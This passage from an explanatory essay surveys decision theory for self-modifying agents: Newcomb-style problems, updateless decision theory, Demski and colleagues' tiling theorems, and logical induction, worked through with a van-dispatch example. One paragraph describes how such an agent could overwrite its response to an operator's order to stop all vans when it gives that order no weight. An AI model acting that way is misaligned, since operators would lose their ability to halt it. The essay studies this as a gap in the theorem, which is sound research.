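With r = 0.9, these come to $900,000 and $101,000. The first is larger whenever r is above 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly better than a coin flip. An agent that rewrites itself causes the predictor to expect something different, and causal decision theory counts that effect.

The agent would choose an odd replacement. If it rewrites itself at noon, it has no causal reason to change how it responds to predictions made before noon, since those are already settled. Its successor would therefore take one box if the predictor made its prediction after noon, and two boxes if it predicted before noon.

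The agent wants money both before and after the rewrite, and may have the same information about the boxes. Sharing a utility function is therefore not enough for trust. The two versions of the agent also have to agree on how to turn it into choices.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own act as evidence about the rest of the world. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but the theory fails in other cases. Demski and colleagues give the example of threats that enforce a contract. Suppose the van program warns its customers that it will sue anyone who doesn't pay, and a lawsuit costs more than the debt. The warning works only if customers believe it. But once a customer has failed to pay, a program following either causal or evidential decision theory would choose not to sue. A program that could foresee this would want to commit in advance to suing.

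### Deciding as if the evidence had not yet arrived

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, is meant to make such binding unnecessary. An agent that follows it takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. In the standard illustration, Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100, provided the agent would have handed over the $10 after heads. The agent knows all this from the start.

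| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average before the flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay when asked | −$10 | +$100 | +$45 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the money. An agent that updates on this fact sees only a loss of $10, so it refuses under both causal and evidential decision theory. An agent following UDT pays, because paying is part of the better policy. The refusing agent's arithmetic is correct, but before the flip it would have paid up to $45 for a device that forced it to hand over the $10, so by the definition of trust it didn't trust its later self.

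*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that an updateless agent may still let its future action depend on what it learns, if it judges this worthwhile by its prior, the set of probabilities it starts with. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Every bias is equally likely at first, and Omega lets the agent watch some demonstration flips before the one that counts.

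In one version, Omega asks what the agent would have done after seeing the same demonstration flips. The best policy is then to estimate the coin's bias from those flips, as an ordinary learner would, and to pay only if the estimated probability of heads is below 10/11, the point at which 10 · P(heads) equals 100 · P(tails). After n demonstration flips that all land heads, the estimate is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The agent would therefore still pay after eight heads in a row (0.9) but refuse after ten (11/12).

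In the other version, Omega gives the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of paying across all the flips it might have seen. Refusing after ten heads would lower the chance of getting the $100 for every possible sequence, so the agent should pay whatever it sees. UDT learns from the flips if and only if Omega takes them into account.

### Choosing an action or choosing a policy

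Dai's first formulation, now called UDT 1.0, chooses the response to one observation at a time. Write π\* for the agent's actual policy and "arg max" for the option that gives the highest value:

π\*(o) = arg max over actions a of E(u | π\*(o) = a)

The agent computes this expectation using its prior. The condition "π\*(o) = a" means "I respond to o with a", and the agent can consider it before knowing how it will respond.

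This version can fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter offers the agent a red and a green button. After the agent presses one, the experimenter erases its memory of the choice, says that this is the second round, and asks it to choose again. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and pressing one of each pays nothing. The agent remembers these rules throughout.

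Pressing green twice is plainly best. But suppose that in the second round the agent gives probability q to having pressed red in the first. Green is then worth 10(1 − q) and red is worth 5q, so UDT 1.0 presses red when

5q > 10(1 − q), that is, when q > 2/3

At q = 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. The same reasoning applies in the first round, so an agent with this opinion of itself will press red twice, and its opinion will prove correct. If the experimenter didn't tell the agent which round it was in, the two observations would be the same, so one decision would settle both presses and the agent would choose green.

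Dai corrected the fault in 2010. UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once:

π\* = arg max over policies π of E(u | π\* = π)

It compares the four possible pairs of presses and picks green twice.

The fault also gives UDT 1.0 a reason to rewrite itself. If the first-round agent could press green and change its second-round response to green, it would be sure of $10. Without the rewrite, it can expect at most the larger of 5q and 10(1 − q), which is less than $10 unless it is already certain that its other press will be green. Any theorem showing that UDT 1.0 trusts itself must therefore exclude situations like this one.

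### Effective policies and the first theorem

To compare an agent that rewrites itself with one that doesn't, Demski and colleagues strip the rewriting out. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but changes nothing. If a robot alters its own circuits with a soldering iron, for example, its counterpart only pretends to. The effective policy replaces every self-modifying action with its counterpart and enters the changed responses directly in the table. For the van program, this could look as follows:

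| Observation | Original policy | Effective policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | Take Mill Road, and change Tuesday's entry to "ring road" | Take Mill Road, and only appear to change something |
| Tuesday | Take Mill Road | Take the ring road |

Both policies send the vans along the same roads. The definition requires that rewrites don't loop forever and that the outcome doesn't depend on the order in which we remove them. It also assumes that every rewrite will work.

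The theorems cover only environments that Demski and colleagues call fair, where success depends on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. A fair environment can punish agents for walking east, because they can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. Their first fairness assumption, Policy Fairness, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

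Theorem 1 states that under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy. The proof is short. Take any self-modifying policy π. Its effective policy contains no self-modification, so working out the effective policy of that policy changes nothing:

eff(eff(π)) = eff(π)

The policies π and eff(π) therefore have the same effective policy, so by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. The agent could do as well by choosing the right table at the start as it could by rewriting itself.

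Demski and colleagues aren't satisfied with this theorem, because it involves hardly any trust. One calculation fixes every response in advance, so the agent never has to rely on a later decision that it can't foresee. The theorem therefore fails the Vingean principle. It's also unrealistic to build a powerful agent this way, because it would have to do new calculations when it meets a new situation.

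### The second theorem

UDT 1.0 makes each decision separately, without knowing what the others will be, so it's a better candidate for Vingean trust. Theorem 2 adds an assumption called Policy Coordination: if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of that policy's actions, judged separately, must also look at least as good as the agent's own action. The button example breaks this assumption when q is above 2/3, because pressing green twice is better overall than pressing red twice, but green looks worse than red in each round.

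UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action if Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination hold. Suppose it did strictly prefer one at some observation o, and so took it. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's action at o looks at least as good as the self-modifying one. This contradicts the strict preference, because the effective policy's action modifies nothing.

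The authors object that this assumes too much of what they wanted to prove. The agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, without considering how it will make them.

### The third theorem

For Theorem 3, the agent has to reason about its own decision rule. Suppose the van program loads its parcels at the north or the south depot tonight. If it wakes up to snow, it will have to choose between the highway and the river road. It has the following expected utilities:

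| Tonight | Highway in snow | River road in snow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North depot | 90 | 60 |
| South depot | 70 | 80 |

The program can also rewrite its response to snow tonight. Write E(x, y) for the expected utility of doing x tonight and y in the snow, and E(x) for doing x tonight and leaving the road to the morning. Let m be the action "load at the north depot and hard-code the river road." In the chain below, x ranges over actions that don't modify the program:

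| Line | Expected utility | Value in the example | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | E(m) | 60 | |
| 2 | = E(north, river road) | 60 | Fine-Grained Fairness |
| 3 | ≤ highest E(x, river road) | 80 | The program may pick the depot that suits the river road |
| 4 | ≤ highest E(x, y) | 90 | It may pick the road as well |
| 5 | ≤ highest E(x, "the road in the best pair") | at least 90 | Faith in Joint Argmax |
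| 6 | = highest E(x, "the road that looks best by itself") | the same | Action Coordination |
| 7 | = highest E(x) | the same | Knowledge of Decision Procedure |

The last line is the value of the best action that leaves the program as it is, so the rewrite can't be worth more than that.

Fine-Grained Fairness is the assumption that a self-modifying action that forces a later response is worth exactly as much as taking the action's harmless counterpart and making that response anyway. Under another assumption, Limited Self-Modification, a self-modifying action changes exactly one later response, can't alter the decision in which it occurs, and can't install a further self-modification. These limits make Fine-Grained Fairness simple enough to write down.

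Lines 3 and 4 need no assumption, because a maximum is never lower than any of the options it covers. Up to this point, the program has referred to specific actions, "highway" and "river road", by name. From line 5 on, it refers to its morning choice only by a description, as the Vingean principle requires. Faith in Joint Argmax is the assumption that this change doesn't lower the value the program expects. If the program knows that in the snow it will take whichever road belongs to the best pair, it must expect at least the value of that pair, even though it doesn't know which road that is.

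Line 6 deals with a difference between this description and UDT 1.0. In the snow, the program picks the road that looks best by itself, given its prediction of what it will do tonight, instead of searching for the best pair. If it gives probability s to loading at the south depot, the highway is worth 90 − 20s and the river road 60 + 20s. The highway looks better as long as s is below 3/4, which agrees with the best pair. But at s = 0.8, the river road looks better, 76 to 74, and the program has the same problem as the agent with the two buttons. Action Coordination assumes that the program is certain this doesn't happen.

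An earlier proof by the same authors made the stronger assumption that learning one of the agent's other choices would never change which action is best. The dispatcher example violates this assumption, because the river road becomes the better choice once we know the parcels are at the south depot. Theorem 3 only requires the separate choice to match the best pair, so it can apply to decisions that affect each other.

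Line 7 requires the program to know its own rule. Under the assumption Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the program is certain that its response to snow will be the output of UDT 1.0. The description "the road that looks best by itself" then adds nothing to what the program already believes, so it can drop the condition.

This improves on the first two theorems. The program trusts its later self because it knows how that self decides, without needing to know which road it will take.

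### How much trust the theorem gives

UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself, but it can be indifferent between modifying itself and staying as it is. In the example, if the program values its later choice correctly, loading at the north depot and hard-coding the highway is worth 90, the same as loading there and deciding in the morning, so it may do either. This usually does no harm by the program's own standard, since an equally good rewrite leads to equally good results in expectation. But the program also has no reason to protect its response to a situation that it thinks will never occur. If it gives no weight to the possibility that an operator will order all vans to stop, it loses no expected utility by overwriting its response to that order, even though the operators may care about that response a great deal.

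A small difference in resource use would break such ties. If a rewrite used up some electricity, the program would not rewrite itself, and if hard-coded entries saved some, it would start replacing its own deliberation with them. The fairness assumptions exclude both cases because, under them, how the agent arrives at its actions makes no difference.

Limited Self-Modification is the most obvious restriction. Installing a new planner changes nearly every response at once, and the successor may modify itself again, so the theorem doesn't cover the dispatcher's original decision. We also can't extend the theorem to larger rewrites by combining single ones. In a three-round version of the button experiment, an agent gets $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds, and nothing otherwise. If the agent is sure that it will press red in the two later rounds, changing one of those presses to green would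 lose it the $5, so no single rewrite looks better than pressing red. Changing both later presses and pressing green now would earn it $10. Every pair of its decisions is well coordinated, as Theorem 3 requires, yet it would strictly prefer the double rewrite.

Demski and colleagues call the restrictions obviously severe but expect that one could relax them a good deal. They suspect that some limit will remain for agents that learn. An agent can't learn whether a rewrite that changes infinitely many responses was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

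Faith in Joint Argmax is less conspicuous but just as demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. We can see what happens without it. Suppose the van program hasn't finished its calculations and puts only 70 percent on the highway's being the road in the best pair. If it treats the other 30 percent as the chance of a simple slip, loading at the north depot and deciding later is worth

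0.7 · 90 + 0.3 · 60 = 81

Hard-coding the highway tonight is worth 90, so the program prefers to commit in advance. The assumption holds if the program expects that choosing after another look at the figures will do no worse than acting on its present best guess. That will often be reasonable, since people usually think longer in the hope of choosing better, but the theorem assumes it without proof. The authors call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle, and *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes a weaker one for agents that learn.

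Statements like Faith in Joint Argmax put one expectation inside another, so the agent also needs probabilities about its own probabilities. This brings back the self-referential sentences that Armstrong's argument had to deal with. Christiano and colleagues' system handles such sentences without contradiction, but no computer can run it, so a proof within it would still describe an idealized agent.

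The largest gap is that Theorem 3 gives conditions under which an agent keeps its values but doesn't model the agent becoming more capable. The earlier and later selves have the same utility function, prior and rule, and the later self acts well only by the standard of that prior. An agent with a foolish prior would satisfy the theorem as easily as one with a sensible prior. According to *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, UDT always maximizes expected utility as calculated at the outset. This works well for clearly defined problems to which the prior gave serious weight, but in some senses the agent doesn't learn.

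### When any action might interfere with the agent

Theorem 3 also requires a clean division between actions that change the agent and actions that don't, which doesn't exist in real machines. Running every processor at full speed may overheat the computer that has to plan tomorrow's routes, and a van that hits a power line may shut that computer down, but neither would be classed as a self-modification. Conversely, an attempt to rewrite one entry may fail or damage another.

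Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, avoids the division by giving every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Suppose an extra delivery run is worth 2 but has a 1 percent chance of wrecking tomorrow's planning, which is worth 90. The expected damage is 0.9, so the van program makes the run. At a 3 percent chance, the expected damage would be 2.7, and the program would keep the van in the depot. The program can therefore value its later decisions and still put them at some risk. This approach describes an agent that is part of its world more naturally, but it makes safety guarantees harder to state, because "the agent never modifies itself" no longer picks out a definite set of actions.

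### Whether theories that update can be defended

These results matter less to someone who thinks UDT is the wrong theory, and many people think that paying Omega after heads is a mistake. One could reconcile UDT with its rivals by saying that they have different uses. On this view, UDT is for choosing the best policy, while causal and evidential decision theory are for choosing the best act for an agent already in a particular situation. Demski argued against this view in 2026, distinguishing between using a decision theory to advise an agent and using it to design one.

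An adviser considers an agent's beliefs and available actions at a single moment. A designer chooses a decision procedure, which gives an action for every such moment, and tests it on a problem. Demski defines a decision problem as a function that takes a decision procedure and returns an outcome and its utility. The definition requires problems to be fair, in the sense that the result can depend on what the procedure would do in several situations, including ones that never arise, but not on its source code.

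He tests this on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The small box holds $1,000, and Omega puts $1 million in the large one only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one empty. Suppose the agent sees that the large box is empty. An adviser who takes this as given recommends taking the $1,000, as causal and evidential decision theory do. UDT recommends leaving it. An agent that would follow UDT's advice finds the large box full, so it never faces the situation in which that advice looks foolish. The large box is empty for an agent that would take the $1,000.

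A critic could answer that a situation no UDT agent can be in is a poor test of UDT. Demski partly agrees, and he raises the same complaint about a standard example in favor of causal decision theory. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself does no harm. Causal decision theory says to smoke. But if all the agents follow causal decision theory and therefore all smoke, smoking is no longer correlated with the lesion among them, so the statistics in the problem are false for them. Demski calls a problem calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs specified in the problem match what happens when the procedure runs. Judging a theory by a problem that isn't calibrated for it seems unfair to him.

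Much depends on how strictly calibration is defined. Under the looser of Demski's two definitions, Omega may consult the agent about an observation that never really happens, and UDT gives the best procedure for any calibrated problem. Under the stricter one, the agent must also have accurate beliefs whenever Omega consults it, so an agent that seems to see an empty box has to consider that Omega may only be imagining the situation. If the probability of that is h, leaving the small box is worth 1,000,000h, since the choice decides what the real box will contain, and taking it is worth 1,000(1 − h). Even an agent that updates will leave the small box if h is above 1/1001. The stricter definition therefore removes many of the cases that made updating look bad. Demski prefers the looser one because it seems more general, but he can imagine concluding that the two cover the same cases.

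He also concedes that UDT needs a prior, which the decision problem doesn't provide. Evidential decision theory needs only the agent's present state, and causal decision theory also needs information about what causes what. In practice, it's often unclear what the right prior would be, for example which mathematical truths it should already contain. This problem is worse when the agents describe the world in different concepts, as a person and an AI system might.

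Someone who wants a decision theory only for advice can still reject the designer's point of view. David Lewis, a leading defender of causal decision theory, wanted it to advise even agents that are somewhat irrational or don't know themselves well, and an adviser can't demand calibrated beliefs from them. But the designer's view is hard to avoid in the tiling problem. An agent deciding whether to rewrite itself is designing a successor, and will compare procedures by how well they do. The causal agent made this comparison before Newcomb's prediction and, by its own standard, preferred a different procedure.

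Demski's last argument is based on what makes something an agent. An agent's decisions ordinarily serve a common purpose, so good advice shouldn't set them against one another. An agent is in conflict with itself if it wants to bind itself before Omega's coin flip but wants to escape that commitment after the coin lands heads.

Demski leaves room for a form of updating. Perhaps the agent cares only about the actual world, so that learning how the coin landed also tells it what it cares about. The heads self and the tails self then have separate interests. Paying gives them −$10 and +$100 respectively, and refusing gives them both nothing. Both outcomes are Pareto-optimal, because switching from either to the other makes one self worse off. The agent may therefore refuse to pay without any failure of reasoning. Demski isn't certain of the details, but on this picture an agent that updates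 has to settle a conflict of interest among its possible selves. It can't do that by maximizing a single expected utility unless it first gives each self a weight.

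## Trust when computation is limited

The theorems about UDT assume that the agent can work out every expected utility its beliefs imply, which no real agent can do. For example, the van program's road map determines the shortest order for 20 stops, but the program may not find that order, because checking every one would take 77 years.

Standard probability theory does not allow an agent to be uncertain about a fact it could compute but hasn't. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the statement is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it, so an agent that obeyed them perfectly would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

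Garrabrant and colleagues call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about the world. Someone who knows a computer's program and input but hasn't worked out the output is logically uncertain, and has to think to find the answer. If they don't know the output because they didn't see the input, their uncertainty is empirical and they have to look.

An agent with no logical uncertainty would gain little from a better planner, because it would already know every conclusion the planner could reach. Extra capability often consists of extra computation, so we learn little about trust in a more capable successor from a tiling theorem that assumes no logical uncertainty.

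### Agents that can look ahead

According to *Seeking Collaborators*, the first big obstacle for probabilistic agents was representing themselves at all, since probability theory lacked the tools for self-reference that logic had. Christiano and colleagues supplied one in 2013. Their probability function P covers a language that includes a name for P itself. For every statement φ and all fractions a and b, it obeys this rule:

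If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

If the probability that the agent's probability function P gives a statement lies strictly inside some range, the agent is certain that it does, but it need not know the exact value. This margin of error blocks Löb's proof. However, P must also respect every logical relation between statements. It therefore gives probability 1 to every theorem, however long the proof, including the theorems that state the digits of π.

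*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) achieves something similar with programs. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could. If an oracle could predict the programs that consult it, a program could ask what it was about to output and then output the opposite. The paper avoids this contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. Suppose a program asks whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to give either answer.

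Agents with such an oracle can model one another as ordinary parts of the environment, so Fallenstein and colleagues offer it as a foundation for game theory. But *Seeking Collaborators* compares the oracle to prophecy, because it lets any computation look ahead to the result of any computation, including its own. A predecessor could look up everything its successor will do, so a tiling theorem for these agents would fail the Vingean principle.

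The oracles are slightly closer to real computers than they sound. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), some of them are limit-computable, which means that a program can keep revising its guess at each answer until the guess settles. But nobody can tell when the last revision has happened, so a dispatcher that has to send out its vans by eight can't know whether its current guess is final. The paper also acknowledges that it's hard to justify assuming that all the players use the same oracle.

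### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction drops the requirement that beliefs respect all logical relations from the start. A logical inductor is a program that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds proven statements to a list, and the inductor predicts which statements the prover will add.

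Garrabrant and colleagues treat the probabilities as market prices. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, and the inductor will buy or sell it on day n at the price Pₙ(φ). A trader is a strategy that turns each day's prices into orders. It exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings grows without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The inductor must meet the logical induction criterion, which requires that no trader run by a reasonably fast program can exploit the market. A program is reasonably fast if the time it needs on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

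If there is no fast way to calculate the nth digit of π for large n, the inductor has to learn to charge about 10 cents for a share in "the nth digit of π is a 7". If it kept charging 5 cents, a trader could buy one share in each of these statements. About a tenth of the shares would pay out $1, for an average gain of 5 cents a share, or about $50 after a thousand purchases. The inductor's prices for a single statement must also settle down. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows this with another trader, who could buy low and sell high without end if a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever.

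A program can meet this criterion. Roughly, it combines all the traders into one firm and looks each day for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because a trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. For example, suppose a trader buys more the further a price falls below 70 cents and sells more the further it rises above 70 cents. The program can set the price at 70 cents, where the trader neither buys nor sells.

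Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on. Its guarantees apply in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

### Expecting to know better later

The property that matters most for tiling is self-trust. Let m be a day later than n, and let 1(φ) be 1 if φ is true and 0 if it isn't. Let I be 0 if the price on day m is at most p and 1 if it is clearly above p, with a gradual rise over a narrow band in between. Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n. Then, for any series of statements that a fast program can list, one for each day,

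Eₙ[1(φ) · I] ≳ p · Eₙ[I]

The symbol ≳ means that any shortfall on the left shrinks to zero as n grows. If the later price has a real chance of exceeding p, we can divide both sides by Eₙ[I] and read the result roughly as

Pₙ(φ, given that Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

If we condition on the inductor later giving φ a probability above 80 percent, its current probability for φ is at least about 80 percent. The inductor doesn't need to work out now what it will discover in the meantime.

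The narrow band is needed because of self-referential sentences. Let φ be "On day m, the price of this sentence will be at most p." If the later price is above p, φ is false, so an inductor that assumes such a price should give φ a probability of 0 instead of p. A sharp cutoff would make the formula fail whenever the price ended up slightly above p. With the band, the formula only requires the inductor to expect that the price won't be clearly above p.

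A related property is that today's price matches the average price the inductor expects later. Otherwise a trader could buy today and sell after the expected rise. Suppose the van program gives a new route a 60 percent chance of being on time, and expects further calculation to move this to either 90 or 30 percent, with equal probability. The route is worth 100 if it's on time and nothing if it's late, while the usual route is worth a certain 70. If the program chooses now, it takes the usual route for 70. If it leaves the choice to its later self, it expects

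0.5 · 90 + 0.5 · 70 = 80

The program therefore prefers to let its later self decide, even without knowing which route that self will pick. This is Vingean trust in a better-informed successor. It doesn't require an assumption like Faith in Joint Argmax, which the third UDT theorem needed to guarantee that choosing later does no harm. But the property concerns beliefs and holds only in the long run. A logical inductor has no goals and takes no actions, so it still needs a decision theory.

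### Eisenstat's limited theorem

*Seeking Collaborators* mentions a limited tiling result by Sam Eisenstat for agents that make decisions using logical induction. Most of the work around it is unpublished, but the outline of the argument is clear.

The agent picks 0 or 1 at every step, and a formula gives the utility of the infinite series of choices. The agent estimates the result of each option and takes the better one. It could instead hand its next few choices to a procedure B, which generates actions by a quick calculation that uses neither observations of the world nor the agent's own prices. Eisenstat proved that, for any fixed number of steps, the agent eventually expects no gain from handing over to B.

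This holds for a single step because the agent picks whatever it expects to be best. For two steps, the agent considers what its later self will think after B has made the first choice. That later self will prefer its own choice to B's second one. The agent shares this preference now, because its present expectation matches what it expects its later self to expect. The same argument extends the result one step at a time.

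The argument requires the agent to judge itself correctly even after B has made choices that the agent wouldn't have made. The agent must assign the same value to "whatever I do next" as to the specific action it will take. A hostile environment can break this condition. Suppose the agent has two actions, and the environment simulates the agent and gives a reward of 1 only for the action it doesn't take. The agent learns that whatever it does will get 0, but it can't tell in advance which action it will take, so it values each at one half and would prefer to let something else choose.

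The more serious restriction is that the agent has to be able to calculate all of B's actions in advance, so B is less capable than the successors that make tiling hard. The theorem gives the van program a reason not to hand over to a simple timetable, but it doesn't cover when the program should trust a planner whose actions it can't predict. The agent also gets little evidence about actions it never takes, which usually include rewriting its own code.

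### A prior from before the agent could think

Combining logical induction with UDT creates a further problem. UDT carries out the commitments that the agent would have made at the outset, when a logical inductor's beliefs can be almost anything because no trader has had time to correct them. The van program might start with the belief that 20 stops are quicker to visit in alphabetical order, and a strict form of UDT would have it plan by this belief forever.

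Demski and colleagues want the agent to treat the results of its thinking as UDT treats observations, acting on them unless it has a good reason not to. The counterfactual mugging with demonstration flips gives an example of such a reason. After ten heads in a row, the chance of heads is above the threshold of 10/11. The agent should therefore refuse to pay if Omega considers only those flips, but it should still pay if Omega considers every sequence the agent might have seen.

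We can see why by valuing the decision from the starting point, before any flips. Since every bias is equally likely, ten heads in a row has probability 1/11. A policy of paying after ten heads then has the following costs and gains:

| What Omega takes into account | Expected cost | Expected gain if the ten flips are heads | Expected gain if they aren't | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
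| Only the flips the agent saw | $0.83 | $0.76 | $0 | Refuse |
| All the flips it might have seen | $0.83 | $0.07 | $4.48 | Pay |

When Omega takes all sequences into account, nearly all the gain goes to versions of the agent that saw something else. Demski and colleagues express this with a standard identity. If φ is the statement "I pay after ten heads," then

E(u | φ) = Σ p(o | φ) · E(u | φ, o)

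where o ranges over everything the agent might have seen. If φ changes neither the probabilities of the other cases nor the utilities in them, the agent can ignore those cases and behave like an ordinary learner. Demski and colleagues would like a limited agent to reason about its own calculations in this way, so that a bad initial opinion about route planning would do little harm once it had better information. They don't yet know how to ensure this.

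### Thoughts as observations

One reason is that it's unclear what counts as an observation for an agent with limited computation. A policy chooses actions based on observations, but the van program may change its decision after an hour of calculation without seeing anything new. Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's full list of beliefs as the observation, so that a policy gives an action for each possible list.

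UDT then has to average over possible belief states, which are too large for the agent to think about. At any time, a logical inductor has priced only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all of tomorrow's prices is far longer than any of them.

Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction, which he hasn't published himself, is an attempt to solve this. He calls the statements that the traders really bet on small and the rest large. The inductor can set the prices of large statements freely without giving any trader an opening. Eisenstat sets them so that today's price for φ is the average of the prices it might have tomorrow:

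Pₙ₋₁(φ) = Σ Pₙ₋₁("tomorrow's price list is Q") · Q(φ)

The sum covers every possible price list Q, with prices rounded so that there are finitely many lists. In the route example, the two lists contain 0.9 and 0.3 and have equal weight, which gives today's 0.6. The next day, the inductor learns which list is real and updates on it by the ordinary rules of probability, so the result of an hour of thinking now counts as an observation.

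The equation also has a useless solution, in which the inductor is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's and so gives no probability to any change. Demski and colleagues therefore want more constraints on the large statements, and they conjecture that such constraints would let UDT 1.0 tile with limited computation. For instance, Martín Soto suggests that an agent that believes a general rule should believe each instance of it, however long. Soto and Demski had earlier produced a version of UDT based on logical induction, but Demski says it wasn't a very good one, and the work didn't lead to a tiling theorem.

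### An error that vanishes on average

A 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims further progress. It is an unreviewed draft on a personal website, so its claims need more checking than those of a published paper.

The note allows the agent to undervalue its later choice by up to ε, where Faith in Joint Argmax allowed no shortfall at all. For any self-modifying action m, it concludes that

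E(m) ≤ highest E(x) + ε

where x ranges over actions that leave the agent as it is. This step is sound. The proof of the third UDT theorem uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and the lines after it are exact equalities, so the error passes through without growing. In the depot example, unfinished calculations reduced the value of loading at the north depot and deciding later from 90 to 81. Here ε is 9, which is exactly how much better it looked to hard-code the highway.

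The agent may also be slightly unsure that it follows its own decision rule, or that the road that looks best by itself belongs to the best pair. The note handles these doubts, again correctly, by adding up the probabilities that each belief is wrong. With utilities between 0 and 1, a 2 percent chance of error before replacing one description of the later choice with another, and a further 2 percent chance after, add at most 0.04 to the bound.

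To make the errors shrink, the note assumes that the agent faces the same pair of decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards. Without deliberate exploration, its main theorem also needs assumptions about the environment, such as that tonight's best action doesn't depend on which road the program takes later. The two depots violate this assumption because the north depot is better for the highway and the south depot is better for the river road. Exploration removes the need for those assumptions. The agent then tries every pair of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. Under the fairness assumption, it can learn the value of a rewrite by trying the harmless counterpart, without risking the rewrite itself. It would still have to try every other available action, including emptying the depots into the river.

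The conclusion is that the agent's preference for modifying itself tends to zero on average, which is much weaker than having no such preference. Suppose the error is 1 at every step whose number is a square (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on) and 0 at all others. The first million steps then contain 1,000 errors, an average of 0.001. The average keeps falling even though the errors never stop. At one of those steps the agent might install a rewrite it can't undo, but the average describes only an agent that can continue as before after a mistake. The note also still considers only rewrites of a single response, so even a complete proof wouldn't cover installing a new planner.

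### The price of being updateless

It's also doubtful that a limited agent should try to be updateless. Suppose Omega replaces its coin with the trillionth digit of π, asking for $10 if the digit is even and paying $100 if it is odd, on the usual terms. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit gives both cases equal probability, so it would like to commit to paying. If it first calculates that the digit is even and updates on this, it will refuse. Agents therefore sometimes gain by not letting their actions depend on a mathematical fact, but they usually gain by using what they know.

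The agent can't avoid this trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. In UDT, the prior determines which facts the agent's actions should depend on, and the prior is the least reliable part of a limited agent.

A bad judgment of this kind can be costly when two agents meet. Suppose two delivery programs each have a van on a one-lane bridge. A van that stands firm while the other backs up gains 3, a van that backs up gets 0, and if both stand firm, each loses 10. A program that waits to see what its rival does can expect a clever rival to stand firm, which leaves it with 0. If it thinks the rival will back up with probability q, committing early to stand firm is better when

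3q − 10(1 − q) > 0, so q > 10/13

Two programs that start with q = 0.8 will both commit, and each will lose 10. With more computation, each might have worked out that the other was reasoning the same way. But a program that computes for longer also gives the other time to commit first.

One possible compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would still pay in the original coin game and would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would lose in the π version, but supporters of the compromise accept this because they expect such cases to be rare. Critics answer that bargaining may often have the same structure, since working out what a rival will do is also a calculation. I find the compromise attractive for a system that people have to rely on, because the system wouldn't be bound by commitments made before it could think. But the compromise gives up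 some of the self-consistency that made UDT a candidate for tiling.

### One inductor for people and one for AI

Demski has moved toward agents that update. On his MATS page, he writes that he has made perfecting decision theory a lower priority and wants a model somewhat closer to what happens at the leading AI companies. In this model, one logical inductor represents human progress in science and philosophy, and another represents the progress of AI. He asks when one should trust the other.

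The self-trust theorem doesn't answer this, because it concerns an inductor's trust in its own later beliefs. But the market provides a partial answer if the traders in the human inductor can see the AI's prices. Suppose the human inductor assigns a probability of 60 percent to each claim in a long series, the AI assigns 80 percent, and 80 percent of the claims turn out to be true. A trader who buys whenever the AI's price is higher pays 60 cents for shares worth 80 cents on average. The human inductor can't let a trader keep profiting this way, so it has to learn to defer to the AI on claims of that kind.

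This kind of trust depends on someone eventually settling whether claims are true. People can check whether a proof is valid or a van arrived on time, but they may never find out whether an AI system's plan was good for them, partly because their idea of what is good may change. The logical induction criterion also permits any finite number of mistakes, as long as no trader can profit from them forever. An inductor could therefore satisfy the criterion and still make a single, disastrous mistake in trusting the AI.

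## How several agents can combine into one

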